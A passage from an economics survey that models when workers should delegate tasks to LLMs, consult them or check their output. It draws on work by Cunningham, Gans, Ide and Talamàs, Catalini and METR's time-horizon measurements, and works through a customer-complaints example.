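To do this, the employee has to know what the LLM was trained on, and almost no user does. Asking how much more to offer a customer who cites a law than one who does not would give the $40 difference directly.

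Cunningham also derives when a worker should work alone, delegate to the LLM or consult it, assuming that delegation takes very little time and consultation slightly more. The worker should delegate if only the LLM has something to add, work alone if only the worker does, and consult if both do. The first employee should delegate because their single case was already among the LLM's cases. The second employee should consult. When delegation and consultation take a realistic amount of time, the gain in accuracy also has to justify it.

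The note is an unfinished draft, and its test for whether the worker has something to add misses some cases. Suppose there are four features, the new question is (1, 1, 1, 1), the LLM has seen (1, 1, 1, −1) and the worker has seen (1, 1, −1, −1). The worker's example is no use on its own, so under Cunningham's conditions the worker should delegate. But the example helps the worker interpret the LLM's answer, so consultation lowers the expected squared error from 3 under delegation to 8/3.

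The draft also describes LLMs in two different ways. Its opening pages say they have more data than people but are worse at extrapolating from it, which would make them good at common problems and bad at rare ones. In the formal results, people and LLMs draw the same conclusions from the same cases and differ only in which cases they have seen.

### Who should ask, and about what

The model predicts that novices will use LLMs more than experts, because more questions are new to them. The same person should also use LLMs more outside their own field. A doctor would ask relatively more legal questions, and a lawyer more medical ones. The complaints employee would ask about consumer law more than about refunds. People used to take some of these questions to a specialist or leave them unanswered, so part of the use would be on tasks the worker did not previously do.

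LLMs should also be more useful for publicly documented systems than for proprietary ones. Cunningham expects software engineers to use LLMs heavily when they work in Python, a popular programming language, and little when they work on a firm's private code. He also expects questions to LLMs about a technology to rise faster than its popularity. Suppose users of a program run into 100 problems a month and the LLM can solve 40% of them. If the number of users doubles and their forum posts raise that share to 60%, the number of problems worth taking to the LLM triples, from 40 to 120.

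LLM use should also be higher in occupations where experience is valuable. Experience adds little when work is so repetitive that everyone soon knows the answers. If every problem is unique, neither a long career nor a large training set helps much. Between these extremes, an experienced worker has learned things that a newcomer can get from an LLM, provided other people wrote them down. Experience with one employer's private systems is also valuable, but an LLM cannot replace it. Cunningham therefore expects more LLM use in occupations where people move easily between employers, since that suggests that the same questions come up everywhere.

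He presents his forecasts for particular occupations as conjectures. He expects physicians to be heavy users and contact center workers to be light ones, because the problems contact center workers face do not resemble those on the internet. The complaints employee would also be a light user, unless the company gave the LLM its records. He expects low use by architects and manual workers too, but mainly because their work does not consist of text, a reason unrelated to what the worker or the machine knows. A related draft, *A Question-answering Model of LLM Capabilities*, adds that people will use chatbots more in domains with few relevant features, because questions in those domains take less effort to describe.

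Cunningham says the model does not explain some uses well, such as alphabetizing a list, doing simple arithmetic or typing out standard code. These take time, but the user already knows how to do them. Much office writing is similar, because once the employee has decided on the offer, most of what remains is typing. Cunningham suggests converting accuracy into time, since people can often get a better answer by working longer, and he treats time savings separately in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026).

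People also ask for pictures and poems that they could not produce themselves but can recognize as good. The model does not cover this case, because its answers are single numbers and, in it, someone who does not know the answer cannot recognize it either. People may have this ability because their knowledge is tacit, or because producing the work is much harder than judging it.

Some of the predictions are weaker tests of the model than they seem, because Cunningham knew much of the usage pattern before he wrote the model down. He had co-written a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which the note cites.

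### How the machine's knowledge grows

An LLM that learns only from people can still know more than any one of them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives several reasons. People mostly write about what they know, so an LLM that imitates them answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. This fails when the people who write most about a topic are the least accurate, as with conspiracy theories. An LLM can also combine cases from different people. If two employees had each handled one of the LLM's two complaints, each would have an error of 8/3 on the new customer, while the LLM has an error of 2.

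Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model how this knowledge builds up task by task. In their model, a machine's output per hour in a task is

f × Dη, with η as an exponent between 0 and 1

where D is the amount of data on the task and f measures how useful the data are. Workers are equally productive at every task, and firms follow the cost rule. Where data are scarce, people therefore have the advantage, and where data are plentiful, machines do.

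Doing the task produces data, whoever does it. Each reply an employee writes becomes an example for the system that may later write such replies. But each example adds less to the system's output than the last. Farboodi and colleagues' simulations set η to 0.2, so doubling a machine's output takes 32 times as much data. A system that produces one acceptable reply an hour after 32 recorded cases would need 1,024 cases to produce two.

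Automation in the model is therefore slow in the long run, even when machines eventually do nearly everything. With a fixed stock of machines and η at 0.2, it eventually takes 16 times as long to halve the share of tasks people do as it took to reach that share. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but they are worth more on other tasks. Data can also spill over from one task to another, as when practice at writing e-mails helps with advertising copy. If every task benefits from every other one, directly or through a chain of tasks, the share that people do shrinks toward zero. Spillovers can still delay automation in some sectors, because rapid learning in another sector, such as software, makes it more profitable to keep using machines there.

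In this model, the thousandth similar complaint still adds something, though less than the first, whereas in Cunningham's formula it adds nothing. The model also assumes that data never go out of date, which suits a stable task such as reading a scan better than one like settling complaints, where customers' expectations change. The link from data to output rests on the assumption, which Farboodi and colleagues call substantial, that productivity rises in direct proportion as a model's statistical error falls, perhaps raised to some power.

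If firms record more of their work, the prediction about private systems could reverse. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI lets firms store and copy local knowledge. It makes old records searchable, extracts unwritten habits from transcripts of skilled people at work, and finds patterns nobody noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but with detailed sales data the executive can now know better. In the complaints department, transcripts of sales calls could reveal what the salesperson promised, and the employee would lose an advantage that no amount of legal training data could have removed.

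In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that AI supplies the context and people produce the general knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of Cunningham's division. Their assumption fits an agent with access to the company's files, while Cunningham's fits a chatbot that has legal knowledge but no information about the customer. In their model, a person who studies a problem learns about their own situation and also adds slightly to general knowledge. Better AI advice gives people less reason to study, so fewer people contribute to that knowledge.

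Shared general knowledge needs renewal in every period because the world changes. Suppose its variance is 0.04, a precision of 25, and change adds 0.02 in each period. To keep the variance at 0.04, people must bring it down to 0.02, a precision of 50, before the next change. They must contribute as much information in each period as they inherited. If AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears, and the advice about individual situations becomes useless without it.

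A simpler model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) has a less drastic outcome. Knowing a fact is worth 1, minus 0.3 if people find it out themselves. They can instead ask an LLM that learned from what earlier people wrote. Asking is better when the LLM is right more than 70% of the time, but the more people ask, the more of the next LLM's training data consists of outdated answers. In the end people are no better off than without the LLM, unless they check its answers and find out the fact themselves when it is wrong. This result comes from simulations, not from real users or trained LLMs. Like the collapse result, it depends on people being the main source of new knowledge.

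### When LLMs exceed what people know

*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes LLMs that share existing knowledge from those that create it. Developers traditionally trained LLMs on human judgments, so the models rarely went beyond what some expert already knew. Developers now also train them against tests that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a program runs faster. Models trained this way can find answers that no one has come across before.

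The clearest case in 2026 came from mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its LLM, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Under Cunningham's simple rule, nobody would have asked an LLM this question, because the answer was not in any LLM's training data.

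This changes several predictions. In the table below, the predictions about computing and access are Cunningham's own. Those about users and subjects apply his earlier reasoning to questions that nobody has answered.

| | LLM shares knowledge | LLM creates knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Novices and people outside their field | Also experts with unsolved problems |
| Best subjects | Well-documented ones | Ones where a test can confirm the result |
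| Computing per problem | Little, since one query gets most of the benefit | Possibly billions of words' worth |
| Access | Developers sell it widely | Developers keep results or license them |

Experts gain most from an LLM that creates knowledge, because they know which problems are open and can judge which approaches are promising. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is closer to consultation than delegation, although one proof is weak evidence of how most experts will work.

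The change in access comes from the value of exclusive knowledge. In Cunningham's sketch of a market, the person with the best production method earns a profit equal to its advantage over the second-best. If everyone can learn the best method from an LLM, that profit disappears. A developer whose LLM discovers a better trading algorithm therefore has good reason to keep the algorithm private and trade with it. Alpöge published his proof, but mathematicians gain recognition by publishing, whereas a trader would lose money.

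The original predictions still hold for everyday questions whose answers someone has already written down. A beginner in the complaints department has as much reason as before to ask an LLM about consumer law. Even an LLM that can make discoveries needs the relevant facts. Cunningham argues that more computing can substitute for more data when a problem has a simple hidden structure, but that answers to a factual question can improve only so far without new facts. If every customer on record has both threatened to sue and been with the company for years, no amount of computing can separate the two effects. The LLM needs the record of a customer who fits only one description, or help from an employee who has dealt with one.

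## When the difficulty of a task is unknown

In the target model, the firm knows how well the worker and the machine can do a task, so it can assign the task once and for all. When difficulty is unknown, the firm can also let the machine try, check the result, and call in the worker only if the attempt fails.

### The try-first rule

Keep w for the worker's cost of doing the task and c for the cost of the machine's attempt. Write k for the checking cost, which is what the worker spends to find out whether the output is good enough. Let p now stand for the probability that the attempt succeeds, not for a variance as before. If a failure sends the whole task back to the worker, trying first costs on average

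c + k + (1 − p)w

Leaving the machine out costs w, so trying first is cheaper when

p·w > c + k

The left side is the work the attempt can be expected to save, and the right side is the price of finding out.

Suppose an employee needs 10 minutes to try the LLM on a letter and check the result, and 60 minutes to write a reply. The LLM is worth trying on any letter where it has more than a one-in-six chance of success. Half the letters are easy, with p at 0.9, and half are hard, with p at 0.05. The first row of the table gives the average minutes per letter. The second row gives the average when checking is slower and an attempt plus a check takes 32 minutes.

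| Time to try and check | Easy letter, tried | Hard letter, tried | Try all letters | Try only easy letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 | 67 | 41.5 | **38** |
| 32 minutes | 38 | 89 | 63.5 | **49** |

In the top row, an employee who cannot tell easy letters from hard ones should try the LLM on all of them, which takes 41.5 minutes per letter on average instead of 60. Knowing the difficulty in advance would cut that to 38, so sorting the letters first saves time only if it takes less than 3.5 minutes each. Trying the LLM on a hard letter wastes 7 minutes on average, while skipping it on an easy letter wastes 44, so the employee should keep trying it on every letter unless fewer than about 14% are easy.

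In the bottom row, trying the LLM on every letter takes longer than not using it at all. An employee who cannot tell easy letters from hard ones therefore writes every reply alone, even though the LLM would still save 22 minutes on each easy one. So not knowing the difficulty can either raise or lower LLM use. An employee who knew it would try the LLM on half the letters in both rows, while one who doesn't will try it on all of them when failures are quick to spot and on none when they are slow to spot. Spotting a letter addressed to the wrong person takes seconds, but spotting a misquoted statute may take half an hour.

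A failed attempt is also evidence about the letter. In the top row, one failure raises the chance that the letter is hard from 50% to 90%. A second attempt would then succeed only 13% of the time, which isn't worth another 10 minutes. Someone who knew the letter was easy would try again. The rule therefore predicts that people will often give up on an LLM after one failure, and that this will sometimes be a mistake even though it was the best choice given what they knew.

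### Who goes first in a hierarchy

In 2000, Luis Garicano introduced a model in which people try to solve problems and pass on the ones they can't, to explain how firms organize knowledge that people cannot write down. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) added AI to it. In the version presented in November 2025, each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1 and works on one project at a time. Every project has a problem whose difficulty x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody knows x beforehand. The person solves the problem if z is at least x, so someone with z = 0.6 solves 60% of problems. Anyone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, and each question takes up a fraction h of the adviser's time, whether or not the adviser has the answer.

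Suppose five complaints employees each have z at 0.6, a specialist has z at 0.9, and h is 0.5. If each employee takes one case, two of the five get stuck on average, and answering their questions takes all of the specialist's time. The team solves 4.5 cases on average, compared with 3.9 if the same six people worked separately. The team does better because the specialist spends no time on cases that an employee could have handled. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked on exceptions.

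Ide and Talamàs model AI as any number of agents that run on rented computing power and all have the same level of knowledge. They assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, so some agents work alone, and the rent for an agent equals what it can produce by itself. Whether the AI makes the first attempt at a task or advises the person depends mainly on how much it knows compared with that person.

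Suppose an AI can solve 60% of problems, as the five employees could. The specialist can rent five AI agents for 3, and together they solve 4.5 cases. That leaves the specialist with 1.5, compared with 0.9 from working alone. The AI tries each case first, and the specialist handles the ones it can't solve. The AI would be useless as an adviser, because any problem too hard for the specialist is also too hard for the AI.

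Suppose an AI can solve 80% of problems and a beginner can solve 40%. The beginner goes first and asks the AI about the other 60%. That takes 0.3 of an agent's time and costs 0.24, so the beginner nets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 instead of the 0.4 from working alone. Ide and Talamàs call an AI "basic" if it knows about as much as the people who used to do routine work, and "advanced" if it knows about as much as those who used to advise them. An advanced AI can still make first attempts for the few people who know more than it does.

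The hierarchy model predicts that beginners will consult an LLM, while experts will delegate to the same LLM and handle what it gets wrong. Experts may use it as much as beginners do, but for a different purpose. In Cunningham's model, beginners also consult an LLM often, but experts use it less.

Technical limits or regulation may restrict an AI to giving advice. Such an AI cannot earn anything on its own, so its advice is cheaper, and the least knowledgeable people gain most from it. An AI that can also work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, though total output is higher. Ide and Talamàs use this difference to explain why some studies find that AI helps novices most and others find that it helps experts most. The explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to the results afterwards, and none of the studies they cite seems to have varied how independently the same AI could work.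 Their evidence on reorganization, which they describe as anecdotal, includes a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said that AI had taken over document review and freed junior lawyers for work with clients. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year, so the survey is at best weak evidence about LLMs.

The model also assumes that everyone knows when they are stuck. An employee who cannot solve a case asks for help, but an LLM may write an equally fluent letter whether or not it has solved the case. The specialist would then have to read all five replies, not just answer two questions. If reading each reply takes 15% of the specialist's time, the specialist can supervise fewer than three agents and nets about 0.86, less than the 0.9 from working alone. In this example, a modest amount of checking removes the advantage of letting the AI go first.

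### If knowledge has no single ranking

The hierarchy needs one scale from easy to hard that applies to everyone. This is often a fair approximation within a profession, since a senior lawyer can usually do what a junior one can, but it is much less convincing between people and LLMs. An LLM may have more knowledge of consumer law than anyone in the complaints department, but it has no information about what the salesperson promised a customer.

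Even within a single job, such as AI research, models can be better at some tasks than others. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported results on AI research tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. The models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

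Suppose an employee and an LLM can each solve 60% of cases. If a single scale ranks all knowledge, they can solve the same 60%, so passing unsolved cases from one to the other achieves nothing. If their successes are independent, at least one of them can solve 84% of cases. An equally good or even worse adviser is then worth asking, and whichever costs less goes first. The case for trying an LLM is therefore stronger when successes are independent than under the single-scale hierarchy.

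It is harder to predict how difficult a task will be for an LLM when people and LLMs don't share a single scale of difficulty. With a shared scale, a letter that an employee finds easy is probably easy for the LLM too, so the employee's own impression helps to decide which letters to hand over. Without one, even an expert who sees at once how hard a case is for people may not know how hard it is for the LLM.

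### Entropy as a measure of difficulty

To compare the difficulty of different tasks, some economists have borrowed entropy from information theory. If a task has several possible answers with probabilities P, its entropy is

H = sum of P × log(1/P)

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the complaints department uses four responses equally often, the entropy of its choice is 2 bits. If 97% of customers get the standard letter and each of the other three responses goes to 1%, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.

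*Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* ranks tasks by their entropy and then measures how badly an AI does each one using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a refund is right half the time and contesting the claim is right the other half. A system that puts the odds at 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.03 bits, and one that puts them at 90 to 10 has 0.74 bits.

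For older AI that follows written rules, the model assumes that divergence rises with complexity, so machines take the simplest tasks. This reproduces the old prediction about routine work. For LLMs, the divergence is instead

C + a/N^α + b/G^β

where N is the amount of data on the task, G is the number of adjustable values inside the LLM, and the other letters are constants. Entropy does not appear in this formula. An LLM can therefore do better at a complex task that people have written about at length than at a simple one that nobody has described.

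The paper concludes that LLMs mostly affect skilled work, but this relies on the assumption that the data cover a range of tasks that skilled workers do. The conclusion agrees with the paper's ratings of Chinese occupations, in which nonroutine analytical work is the most exposed and interpersonal work is among the least exposed. LLMs produced those ratings, which had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings by human experts. The ratings measure exposure, so they do not show how well an LLM performs.

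Entropy also leaves out much of what people mean by difficulty. The verdict in a murder trial has at most one bit of entropy, and so does whether a light is on. Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is beforehand, but not how much work it takes to settle or how serious a mistake would be.

### When partial automation is cheapest

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, use entropy to work out how much of a task an AI leaves for people. Their setting is computer vision, meaning software that recognizes what is in an image. Write H_task for the uncertainty before anyone has looked, H_AI for what remains after the AI has, and H_req for what remains when a worker has done the job to the usual standard. The share of labor that the AI saves on the visual part of the task is

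r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

up to a maximum of 1, which is full automation. Suppose the phone company sorts photographs of broken phones into eight equally common kinds of damage, so H_task is 3 bits. If the AI leaves 0.9 bits and the usual standard leaves 0.2, r is 2.1/2.8, or 75%.

The company should buy the AI if the labor it saves costs more than the AI does. Write W for the labor cost of the whole task and δ for the visual share of it. The condition is then

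δ·r·W > cost of an AI with that accuracy

If a company pays workers $100,000 a year for sorting and all of the sorting is visual, the AI in the example saves $75,000. A better AI that leaves 0.55 bits would save another $12,500. If it costs an extra $20,000, the company should stay with the first AI and keep some of the workers.

Li and colleagues argue that this happens often, because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. To estimate how fast the cost rises, they trained an image-recognition model in 80 settings. For a yes-or-no task, a small system could replace 80% of the labor, and one with more data and computing could replace 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the figures were 35% and 75%.

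An imperfect AI saves more time under Li and colleagues' formula than under the try-first rule, where a failed attempt saves nothing. In the formula, working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes, and the worker takes over exactly where the AI stopped. Li and colleagues defend this with psychology experiments in which people's reaction times rose in step with the entropy of the choice, though pressing the right button is very different from reading an X-ray. They also cite a large experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not always improve their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues later favored letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and giving people the rest. With that division, also showing people the predictions added little. The AI's confidence then serves the same purpose as advance knowledge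 of difficulty in the complaints example.

To apply the model to the US economy, in late 2023 Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people, each familiar with an occupation that involves visual tasks. Respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes on a task and how often they would if they had to guess, for example while blindfolded. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many separate judgments each task required and how many categories each judgment had, and five researchers reviewed these estimates.

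If every firm has to develop its own system, automation is cost-effective for about 11% of visual work, measured by labor costs. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. Over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because only very large ones have enough visual work to justify the development costs.

If one system instead serves the whole economy, automation is cost-effective for 99.6% of those labor costs, and full automation accounts for 95.8 of those percentage points. This weakens the paper's claim that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, since partial automation almost disappears when systems are shared more widely. LLM developers sell one model to many customers, so LLMs are closer to the shared case than to the 11% case. But neither figure applies directly to LLMs, because a task like writing a complaint letter has no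 fixed list of right answers, and someone still has to supply the context.

### How success falls with the length of a task

Researchers who test LLMs often use a simpler measure of difficulty: how long the task takes a person. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* has the broadest evidence on office work. The study turned 6,648 O\*NET tasks into 12,078 specific assignments and gave each assignment to five of 41 LLMs. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

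About 60% of the roughly 60,000 ratings reached that level, and 27% were a 9, meaning the work was better than an average worker's. Task length made little difference. By the fitted curve, LLMs succeeded on about 63% of tasks that take a person one hour and 57% of those that take ten. Making a task ten times longer lowers the log odds of success by 0.27.

The LLMs came out between June 2023 and August 2025, so current ones probably do better. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is the "rising tide" of the title. The alternative is a "crashing wave", in which a model goes quickly from failing to succeeding on tasks of a particular length.

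METR's tests, which are largely of software tasks, look more like a wave. METR times skilled people on each task and then runs the AI on it. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the tasks in January 2026 and got the same long-run doubling time (METR, 2026).

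*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

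*Crashing Waves* fitted its own kind of curve to the METR data of Kwa and colleagues and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as in the survey. If an LLM succeeds at a task 60% of the time, making the task ten times longer would lower its success rate to 53% under the survey's slope and to 34% under the slope from the METR data.

The team tested several explanations for the gap. Dropping METR's shortest tasks only changed METR's slope to −0.99. Workers' time estimates would have to be off by an implausibly large factor, typically 5.5, to explain the gap. Separate curves for each LLM were mostly no steeper than the combined curve. The team favors the explanation that METR's tasks have more definite right answers and the survey's tasks draw on a wider mix of skills.

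The subject alone can't explain why the survey's curve is flatter than METR's, because computer and mathematical jobs in the survey had a slope of only −0.29. The form of the test may matter more. Each survey assignment was about 150 words long, contained all the necessary information and allowed an answer of at most 700 words. If a report takes a person ten hours, nine of them may go into collecting facts that the assignment already supplied. The survey's judges also only read the answers, so they could miss an error that would make a program crash. Both features would tend to flatten the curve. So the survey is probably a better guide to tasks that involve writing up known facts, and METR's tests are probably a better guide to tasks with many steps that all have to work.

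METR's curve also varies in steepness. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a constant slope. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. Many everyday office tasks take between 2 and 30 minutes.

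The slope matters for the try-first rule because the same letters may be slow for the employee and hard for the LLM. In the complaints example, every letter took the same time to write. If easy letters take 30 minutes and hard ones 90, the average is still 60, but trying the LLM first on every letter now takes about 54 minutes on average instead of 41.5, because the LLM mostly succeeds on letters the employee could have written quickly.

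How steeply the chance of success falls with task length matters even more when checking takes longer for longer tasks. If trying the LLM and checking its output together take half as long as doing the task by hand, trying saves time on average only when the chance of success is above 0.5. The longest task worth trying is then at the LLM's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Starting from the survey's 63% for a one-hour task, that limit is about three hours with METR's slope and about 100 hours with the survey's. If trying and checking instead take 10 minutes for a task of any length, longer tasks are always more worth trying, even with METR's steeper slope, because task length grows faster than the chance of success falls.

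A flat curve also makes a task's length a poor predictor of whether an LLM can do it. An employee who knows that a job will take a day still has to try the LLM to find out. Records of what people ask LLMs cannot easily provide the missing information, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to bring.

Failed attempts probably waste less time than the rule assumes. At most a tenth of the survey's answers scored below 4, which meant they had to be largely or completely redone. At least 30% therefore scored from 4 to 6, which meant they were useful after editing. In the complaints example, a failed draft that still saves the employee 10 minutes of writing makes up for the time spent on the attempt and the check.

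None of these tests measures how long the attempt and the check take. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that estimating time saved from them would require data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. It suggested getting the data from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools.

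## When the worker cannot tell whether the machine is right

The try-first rule assumes the employee can spend k to find out whether the LLM's letter is good enough. For some letters, checking would take longer than writing the reply, so the employee has to either trust the LLM or do without it. A single accuracy figure doesn't help much with that choice, because an LLM may answer one question about a cancelled contract correctly and get a very similar one wrong.

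### Known points and the gaps between them

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, represents this unevenness by placing all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Complaints, for example, could be ordered by the amount in dispute. The right answer varies randomly along the line. The difference between the right answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks, so a known answer is a better guide to nearby tasks than to distant ones. The LLM has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between each neighboring pair by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next.

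If a gap has width X and the task lies at a distance s from one end, the variance of the LLM's error is

s(X − s)/X

The error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is X/4. Averaged across the gap, it is X/6.

A perfect answer is worth 1, and doing without the LLM is worth 0. If q is the user's tolerance for error, using the LLM is worth 1 minus the ratio of the error variance to q, so the user gains from the LLM on any task where the error variance is below q. In the delegation rule, this tolerance was v_H + (w − c)/A.

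A user who cannot see the gaps has to rely on the average error. With λ known points per unit of line, the average gap is 1/λ wide, but the average error is higher than the 1/(6λ) this width implies, because a random task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The spans average 5 meters, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

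The same weighting works for tasks. Weighting each gap by its width gives the mean squared width divided by the mean width. For points scattered at random, these are 2/λ² and 1/λ, so the average task lies in a gap 2/λ wide, twice the width of the average gap. Dividing by 6 gives an average error of 1/(3λ), and the user should adopt the LLM when

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Suppose q is 0.1. If λ is 2, the average error is 0.167 and the user should not adopt the tool. If λ is 5, the average error is 0.067 and the user should adopt it. When λ is 2, a test with one question from each gap would give a misleading average error of 0.083, which is below q. A company that relied on this test would adopt the tool and be worse off on average.

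Doubling the number of known points halves the average error, but the average task still lies in a gap twice as wide as the average gap. This is one explanation for why LLMs keep improving on tests and still surprise their users. Spacing the points evenly would help as much as doubling their number. With λ at 2, even spacing would cut the average error to 0.083 and make adoption worthwhile.

The doubling depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line, regardless of where the known points are. In practice, people write most about the problems they have most often, so an LLM's training data are probably densest where most questions arise. The task-based model therefore seems likely to overstate the error on common questions about consumer law. It better describes unusual complaints and questions about the company's own systems.

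### Seeing where the LLM is reliable

If the user can see the error variance for each task before deciding, they delegate the safe tasks and do the rest without the LLM. When q is 0.1, every task in a gap narrower than 0.4 is safe to delegate, but in a gap of width 1, only tasks within about 0.11 of either end are safe. The values in the table follow from Gans's formulas.

| | Value if used on every task | Value if used only where reliable | Share of tasks delegated in the second case |
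|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | −0.67 | **0.21** | 41% |
| λ = 5 | 0.33 | **0.46** | 78% |

With λ at 2, a user who can see the gaps should delegate 41% of tasks to the LLM, while one who cannot should delegate none. With λ at 5, seeing the gaps lowers the share of tasks delegated from 100% to 78% but still makes the user better off. Better information about reliability can therefore raise or lower LLM use, just as knowing a letter's difficulty could.

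Knowing the error variance of an LLM's quick answer also helps a user decide whether to get a slower, more expensive one. Suppose the slow mode costs 0.2 and adds an independent estimate with an error variance of 0.05. With q at 0.1, the slow mode is worth paying for only when the quick answer's error variance is above about 0.043. A user who doesn't know that variance has to pay for the slow mode every time or never.

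Real users have to learn where an LLM is reliable, and this takes a lot of checking. The LLM in the first section writes a bad reply one time in 20. An employee who checks 20 of its replies has a 36% chance of finding no bad ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 are bad, the employee would have to check 59 replies and find no bad ones.

That is for a single kind of letter. If letters differ in three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds, and testing each separately would take 472 letters. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds, and it would take over 60,000. In Gans's model, a test also reveals something about similar tasks, so the user needs fewer tests. He derives what he calls a speed limit on this learning, but the formula caps the uncertainty that can remain after a given number of tests, so it guarantees minimum progress and does not prove that learning must be slow.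 The number of ways tasks differ is a stronger reason to expect slow learning, and it suggests that people will learn faster in a narrow job with standard forms than in an open-ended one.

Cautious users may also stop learning what the LLM can do. Suppose the employee finds that it handles contract disputes badly and stops giving it any. A new version then handles them well, but the employee doesn't find out because they now write all those letters alone. Gans shows that such an improvement is worth nothing to the user until they experiment again. Improvements are easier to discover in tasks close to those the user already delegates. Gans assumes that new versions are never worse at anything, which favors developers. If some are worse, users have good reason to be wary of experimenting, and improvements may stay hidden for longer.

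### When checking is the expensive part

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms automate a task when someone can measure its result, however simple or complex the task is. Developers can train an LLM against that measure, and the firm can use it to decide whether to accept the output. On this view, a complex calculation that a computer can confirm is easier to automate than a short condolence letter. Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones by what it costs to automate and to check.

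| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": machines do it and people check | "Runaway risk": machines do it and errors build up |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan": people do it and others can judge the result | "Pure tacit": people do it and the result is hard to judge |

Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway-risk zone to grow. More computing power and data keep making automation cheaper, but checking is limited by how fast people can read and how long it takes to learn the outcome. They also expect a shortage of people who can check, because junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work that LLMs may take over.

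The complaints example shows why a firm might skip the checks. Suppose a bad reply does $400 of harm, of which the firm pays $100 and the customer bears the rest. With the costs and error rates from the first section, an unchecked LLM reply costs the firm $5.30 on average, compared with $16 for a reply from the employee. If we include the customers' losses, the averages are $20.30 and $19, so the firm picks the option that is worse overall. A check that caught every bad LLM reply would save the firm $5 a letter, enough to pay for ten minutes of the employee's time, but would save the firm and its customers $20 together, enough for 40 minutes.

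A second LLM could check the replies more cheaply. If it catches 90% of the first one's mistakes, bad replies fall from one in 20 to one in 200. But Catalini and colleagues warn that two LLMs with similar training may have the same blind spots. If the second catches only 20% of the mistakes, one reply in 25 is still bad, and the firm may wrongly believe it has solved the problem.

The argument is weaker as a general theory of which tasks firms automate. "Measurable" can mean that a developer can score millions of practice answers, or that an employee can judge a given letter in a minute, and tasks often meet one definition but not the other. A developer can hire lawyers to grade sample letters, but that doesn't help an employee who has no lawyer to ask. The theory also needs a way to rate how measurable a task is before anyone automates it. Otherwise, one could call any task that firms automate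 measurable after the fact.

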